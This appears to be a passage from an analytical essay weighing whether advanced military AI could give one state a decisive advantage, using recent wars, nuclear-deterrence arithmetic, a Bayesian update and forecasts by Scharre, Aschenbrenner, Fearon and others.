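CNAS analyst Scharre cites two relevant figures in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Biddle found that the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart in land wars from 1956 to 1992. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by three months. If a rival is three months behind and AI makes military progress ten times faster, the leader is two and a half years ahead, which is an ordinary gap by Biddle's measure. If progress is a hundred times faster, the same three months give the leader roughly the lead the coalition had over Iraq.

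The true gap could be longer than three months, since companies hold back some of their most capable models. It could also shrink as research speeds up, because AI that helps the leader invent would probably help the follower spy and reverse-engineer. Kokotajlo concluded within months that one of his key arguments was flawed and replaced it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

A tenfold speed-up of the whole process is also hard to achieve. As in a kill chain, the steps that stay at human speed limit how much faster a weapons programme can go. If building, testing and training take a tenth of a programme's time and stay at human speed, even instantaneous research makes the programme only ten times faster. In most programmes they take far more than a tenth. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories and the weapons too. That may eventually be right, but his forecast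 then depends on robotics as much as on machine intelligence, and rivals are likely to notice new factories.

### Does AI level the field?

In Ukraine, many of the better-known leads shrank or disappeared within about a year. Scharre expects AI models to spread even faster. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, which lets them catch up at a fraction of the cost. He wrote in June that within a few months China's military would have access to models as capable as those the United States had used against Iran, and that other armies and armed groups would get similar tools. Cheap drones are already available almost everywhere. He concludes that the United States will not have a lasting lead in AI or drones.

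The war on Iran supports part of this argument. In 39 days Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. They destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including an E-3 radar plane from a fleet that now has only 15. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles. Aschenbrenner had cited the interception of "99%" of a 300-missile Iranian attack on Israel as an example of what better technology can do. The 2026 war supports his point less well, because defenders can sustain that rate only while they have interceptors.

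Still, a weak state that can hurt a strong one is not its military equal. Iran could do almost nothing to stop the bombing. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, finds that drones have made armed groups such as Hamas and the Houthis faster and more efficient but have given them no operational or strategic advantage. That fits most such groups but seems too strong for the Houthis, whose drones and missiles drove much of the world's shipping away from the Red Sea.

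The technology investor Charles Ferguson rejects the levelling argument. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) he compares drone warfare to the early internet, where many small firms gave way to a few giants. He expects AI running in huge data centres to control enormous drone forces that only major powers can afford. He argues that the United States did badly in Iran because its military was obsolete. He thinks that flying tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day over Iran's coast could have let it destroy many more boats and launchers and possibly keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

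Nobody has fielded such a force, so his claim about Hormuz is a guess. The Pentagon was aiming for 300,000 drones by 2027, about a twentieth of his estimate of Ukraine's output. But he is probably right that scale will matter. If two armies have the same model but one can run a thousand times as many copies, they are far from equal. Scharre makes a similar point about computing power, which is why he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

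Neither view implies that a single state will dominate. Ferguson expects two AI superpowers, the United States and China, and a large American lead over Iran would be nothing new. Scharre hopes that good policy could stretch a three-month American lead to 18 months, which he calls a small edge in a constant race. But at ten times the normal pace, 18 months would bring 15 years of progress, so the lead is small only if AI does not speed up military research as much as Aschenbrenner expects.

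### Armies that change slowly

An army also has to absorb what it invents or copies, as Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity emphasises. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists political, industrial, testing and integration problems that slow adoption in the American military.

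Armies at war need not take decades to adapt. The United States took years to respond properly to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but according to Scharre it fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half once the defence secretary made them a priority in 2007. Ukrainian engineers adapt their software in weeks. This is less encouraging for forecasts of decisive advantage, because a country with a sudden lead in AI would probably be at peace. It would have to reorganise its forces without the pressure that made Ukraine move fast, and its rivals would have time to prepare.

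Ruzic warns that in a long war, if adversaries field autonomous weapons and countermeasures faster than the United States does, its periods of superiority will get shorter and will erode as operations go on.

Someone who expects decisive advantage could answer that an army made up mostly of robots could switch to a new doctrine overnight, because robots don't need retraining and have no careers to protect. That would remove one obstacle, but somebody would first have to build the robots and persuade a government to entrust its defence to them.

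### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to decisive advantage over a major power. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the population behind it. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its warheads make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. How much a state cares about the issue therefore matters at least as much as how strong it is.

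To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a state would need either to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of those that survived. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage them, and factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker can destroy any one of them with a probability of 99%. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is

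0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If missile defence stops 94% of the warheads that survive, the chance that no warhead gets through rises to 94%. Ukraine reported stopping that share of drones in one raid in May, but warheads are much harder to stop. With the same defence, the chance falls to 55% if the attacker's probability of destroying each launcher is only 90%.

The attacker also cannot know which figure is right. Fearon argues that nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire arsenal, so any estimate of success would come from simulations full of assumptions. A president whose true chance of success was 94% might reasonably decline to attack, because the president couldn't distinguish it from 55% and would lose cities if the attack failed.

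The defender has inexpensive ways to make an attack harder. It can add decoys, keep launch systems off any network, and move missiles by coin toss, so that no intelligence can predict where they will go. It can also deliver weapons without missiles, for instance by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields. He also relays a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior.

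After more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, American forces had still not found enough of Iran's boats, launchers and mines to make the strait safe. Searching for nuclear launchers across Russia would be harder, and missing a few would be far more dangerous. Future sensors may be much better, but they will still have to find almost every launcher.

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every loss. Ukraine held part of Russia's Kursk region for months, and its drones regularly hit Russian refineries. Fearon says that AI won't make it safe to conquer a nuclear state or threaten its vital interests, but that battlefield AI could still decide who holds marginal territory. That kind of advantage would matter greatly to Taiwan or Ukraine even if it never amounted to domination.

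### Outthinking the enemy

The wonder-weapon scenario that most resembles today's target recommendation systems is AI that plans better than any general. Weisiger accepts that AI might do this, but doubts that planning alone could bring easy victories. Enemies learn to be unpredictable, so even the best possible plan sometimes fails. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 was a brilliant gamble, but a faster Allied response could have cut off the attacking army. Against an enemy that has dug in, dispersed and prepared its fire, even the best plan of attack would still bring heavy losses.

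His argument is strongest for a single battle between similar armies. An army that makes slightly better choices thousands of times a day could build a large lead without ever winning easily. DASH suggests that software can already plan faster than people on set problems, but it provides little evidence about long contests against an opponent who is also learning. Weisiger thinks most of the benefits of speed will arrive well before AGI, in which case many armies would have them by then.

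### Why these wars may be a poor guide

The best reason to discount the record is that these wars used narrow, cheap AI. A $70 guidance module can follow a truck, but it can't design a better module, and improving its tracking would not lead to the inventions Aschenbrenner describes. The language models in Maven are more general, but they were mostly used by existing staffs, with existing weapons, in a war whose aims kept changing.

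A military analyst in early 1945 could have made the same mistake by concluding that bombing seldom decides wars. The conclusion would have been reasonable, since five years of bombing had destroyed much of Germany without making its government surrender, but it would have given no indication that the atomic bomb was coming.

Later events support the sceptics, though. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not come to dominate the world. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one participant argued that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities immediately. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. Nobody can settle this, but production clearly mattered. By most accounts the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946,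 and even nuclear weapons took several years of manufacturing before they could threaten a whole country.

The case for decisive advantage is therefore strongest for capabilities that need no manufacturing, such as cyberattacks and codebreaking. For example, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, and they have withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms.

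If software can find a weakness in an enemy's encryption, a government could exploit it the same day and read messages it had intercepted years earlier. The enemy would have no captured wreckage from which to learn the method. The long secrecy around Allied codebreaking in the Second World War shows that an advantage of this kind can last.

Other details suggest a shorter lead. Two companies reached similar results separately, which makes it more likely that a third could. Every rival also knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Defences already exist. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, and both plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. They see no immediate threat to the public, and Bloomingbit reported that the Financial Times had found the results do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online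 finance. Being able to read an enemy's messages also doesn't give control over the enemy. The Allies broke German codes but still had to fight Germany until May 1945.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Breaking a cipher or a computer system is easy to verify, since the message becomes readable or the intruder gets in. Winning a war is far more open-ended. If the gap persists, AI should produce large surprises in cyber operations and cryptography well before it produces better strategy.

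Sceptics usually argue that an enemy can protect itself from cyber operations by keeping its vital systems off any network. That works better for launch controls than for power grids, railways and military supply software. Weisiger points out that Russia never disabled Ukraine with cyberattacks, though it had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal. But Russia's hackers were human, so this is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

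Military superiority has not produced political results in Gaza and Iran, but believers in decisive advantage also argue that robots could change this. A state with millions of robots could occupy a country without losing soldiers, which would remove a major reason why stronger powers go home. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a small country, but attacking a nuclear-armed one would still be dangerous.

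### Working out the update

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, shows how much these arguments matter. Suppose someone believed before these wars that AI had a 30% chance of one day giving a state decisive advantage. The evidence is that military AI helped in many engagements and some campaigns, won no war by itself, and gave most of its users leads that their enemies soon narrowed.

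If decisive advantage is not coming, that is about what anyone would expect, so give it a likelihood of 90%. If decisive advantage is coming, suppose the same evidence is 70% likely. The new probability is

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.21 / 0.84 = 25%

If the evidence is only 30% likely when decisive advantage is coming, the updated probability of decisive advantage is 0.09 / 0.72, or 12.5%. The table shows the result for other starting probabilities.

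| Probability before the wars | Evidence 90% likely if decisive advantage is coming | 70% likely | 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 54% | 33% |

Sceptics and believers mostly disagree about how decisive advantage would come about. If it comes gradually, with each generation of military AI giving a bigger and longer lead than the last, the leads should probably have begun to grow by now, and the chance of seeing the evidence we have is low, say 30%. If it comes abruptly, once AI can do most research by itself, wars fought with $70 modules should look exactly as they did. The chance of seeing this evidence is then 90%, the same as if decisive advantage were never coming.

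If the original 30% was made up of 20 points for the abrupt route and 10 for the gradual one, the average likelihood is 70% and the total falls to 25%. The gradual route drops from 10% to under 4%, while the abrupt route rises slightly, to about 21%. These wars therefore give people good reason to change their minds if they expected today's drones and targeting systems to grow steadily into a decisive lead, but little reason if they already expected an abrupt change, as Aschenbrenner does.

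The abrupt route should probably be reduced somewhat too, because the difficulty of turning firepower into political results should affect any technology. Cutting its likelihood from 90% to 80% lowers the total to 23%. So for someone who began at 30%, a forecast in the low twenties seems more reasonable than 12.5%, unless they were relying almost entirely on the gradual route.

Applying the formula separately to each war would overstate the evidence, because the wars share the main reason for doubt, which is that the AI in them was narrow. Eight such conflicts are worth little more as evidence than one, yet using the 70% figure for each would push the estimate down to about 5%.

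### Forecasts on record

The 30% is only an example, since the forecasts discussed here are mostly in words, not numbers. Fearon thinks a decisive wonder weapon or a sudden shift in the balance of power is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. Weisiger finds it "almost impossible to envision" rational leaders attempting a disarming nuclear strike. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected a decisive lead only if AI improved very fast and took most of the world by surprise.

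Other forecasts concern dates or the speed of copying. Miles Brundage, in the same volume as Fearon, expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, forecasts AGI within a decade or sooner. Surveys of AI researchers also commonly ask when such systems will arrive. These dates don't show whether one country would gain a decisive advantage, because AGI could arrive in several countries within months of each other. A forecast about the speed of copying is more useful here. According to Scharre, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April 2026 that he expected the most advanced cyber abilities of the time to be freely available within 12 to 18 months.

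Forecasters' past records help a little in judging their claims about decisive advantage. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 check of the dated predictions in *Situational Awareness*, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner's argument about decisive advantage is right only if both kinds of prediction are, since it depends on how rivals and governments behave as well as on how capable AI becomes.

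Overestimating or underestimating the chance of decisive advantage could be dangerous. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that governments in smaller wars might rush poorly controlled AI into use because they expected it to be decisive. Governments that dismissed the possibility would avoid those risks, but might protect their launch systems and replace vulnerable cryptography too late.

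### Observations that would favour each side

The cryptographic discoveries will provide an early test. If a Chinese company or university finds the same weaknesses within a few months, that will support the sceptics, even for capabilities that exist only as software. If nobody else has found them after two or three years of trying, a lead of that kind can last much longer than the leads in Ukraine. Secrecy will make the result harder to interpret, because a government that found the weaknesses might not disclose them.

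Clark forecasts that by some time between April and October 2027, anyone will be able to download a model with the cyber abilities that only the leading companies had in April 2026. A much longer delay would mean that the leaders are pulling away. Forecasts of decisive advantage would also be more credible if the lag that Epoch measures grew from three months to a year or more while the companies' own research sped up.

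The most useful battlefield evidence would be how long a lead lasts once large numbers of drones can find and attack targets on their own. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* predicts that the first military to use drones run by language models on a mass scale will have a decisive advantage in firepower. If that military were still far ahead after two years against an enemy as capable as Russia or Ukraine, the gradual route to decisive advantage would look much more likely than it does now. If the enemy had its own version within a year, as happened with fibre-optic drones, the prediction would have failed.

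The time a major power takes to turn an idea into a weapon in service is less visible but probably more important. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires that time to fall about tenfold across the whole process, including factories and tests. If design took days but fielding still took years, the sceptics would be right that fielding is the bottleneck, however good the designs were.

Changes in nuclear forces would be harder to interpret. A government that began moving submarines into lakes, keeping more bombers in the air or adding decoys might have secret evidence that AI could find its weapons. It might also just fear what a rival was about to build.
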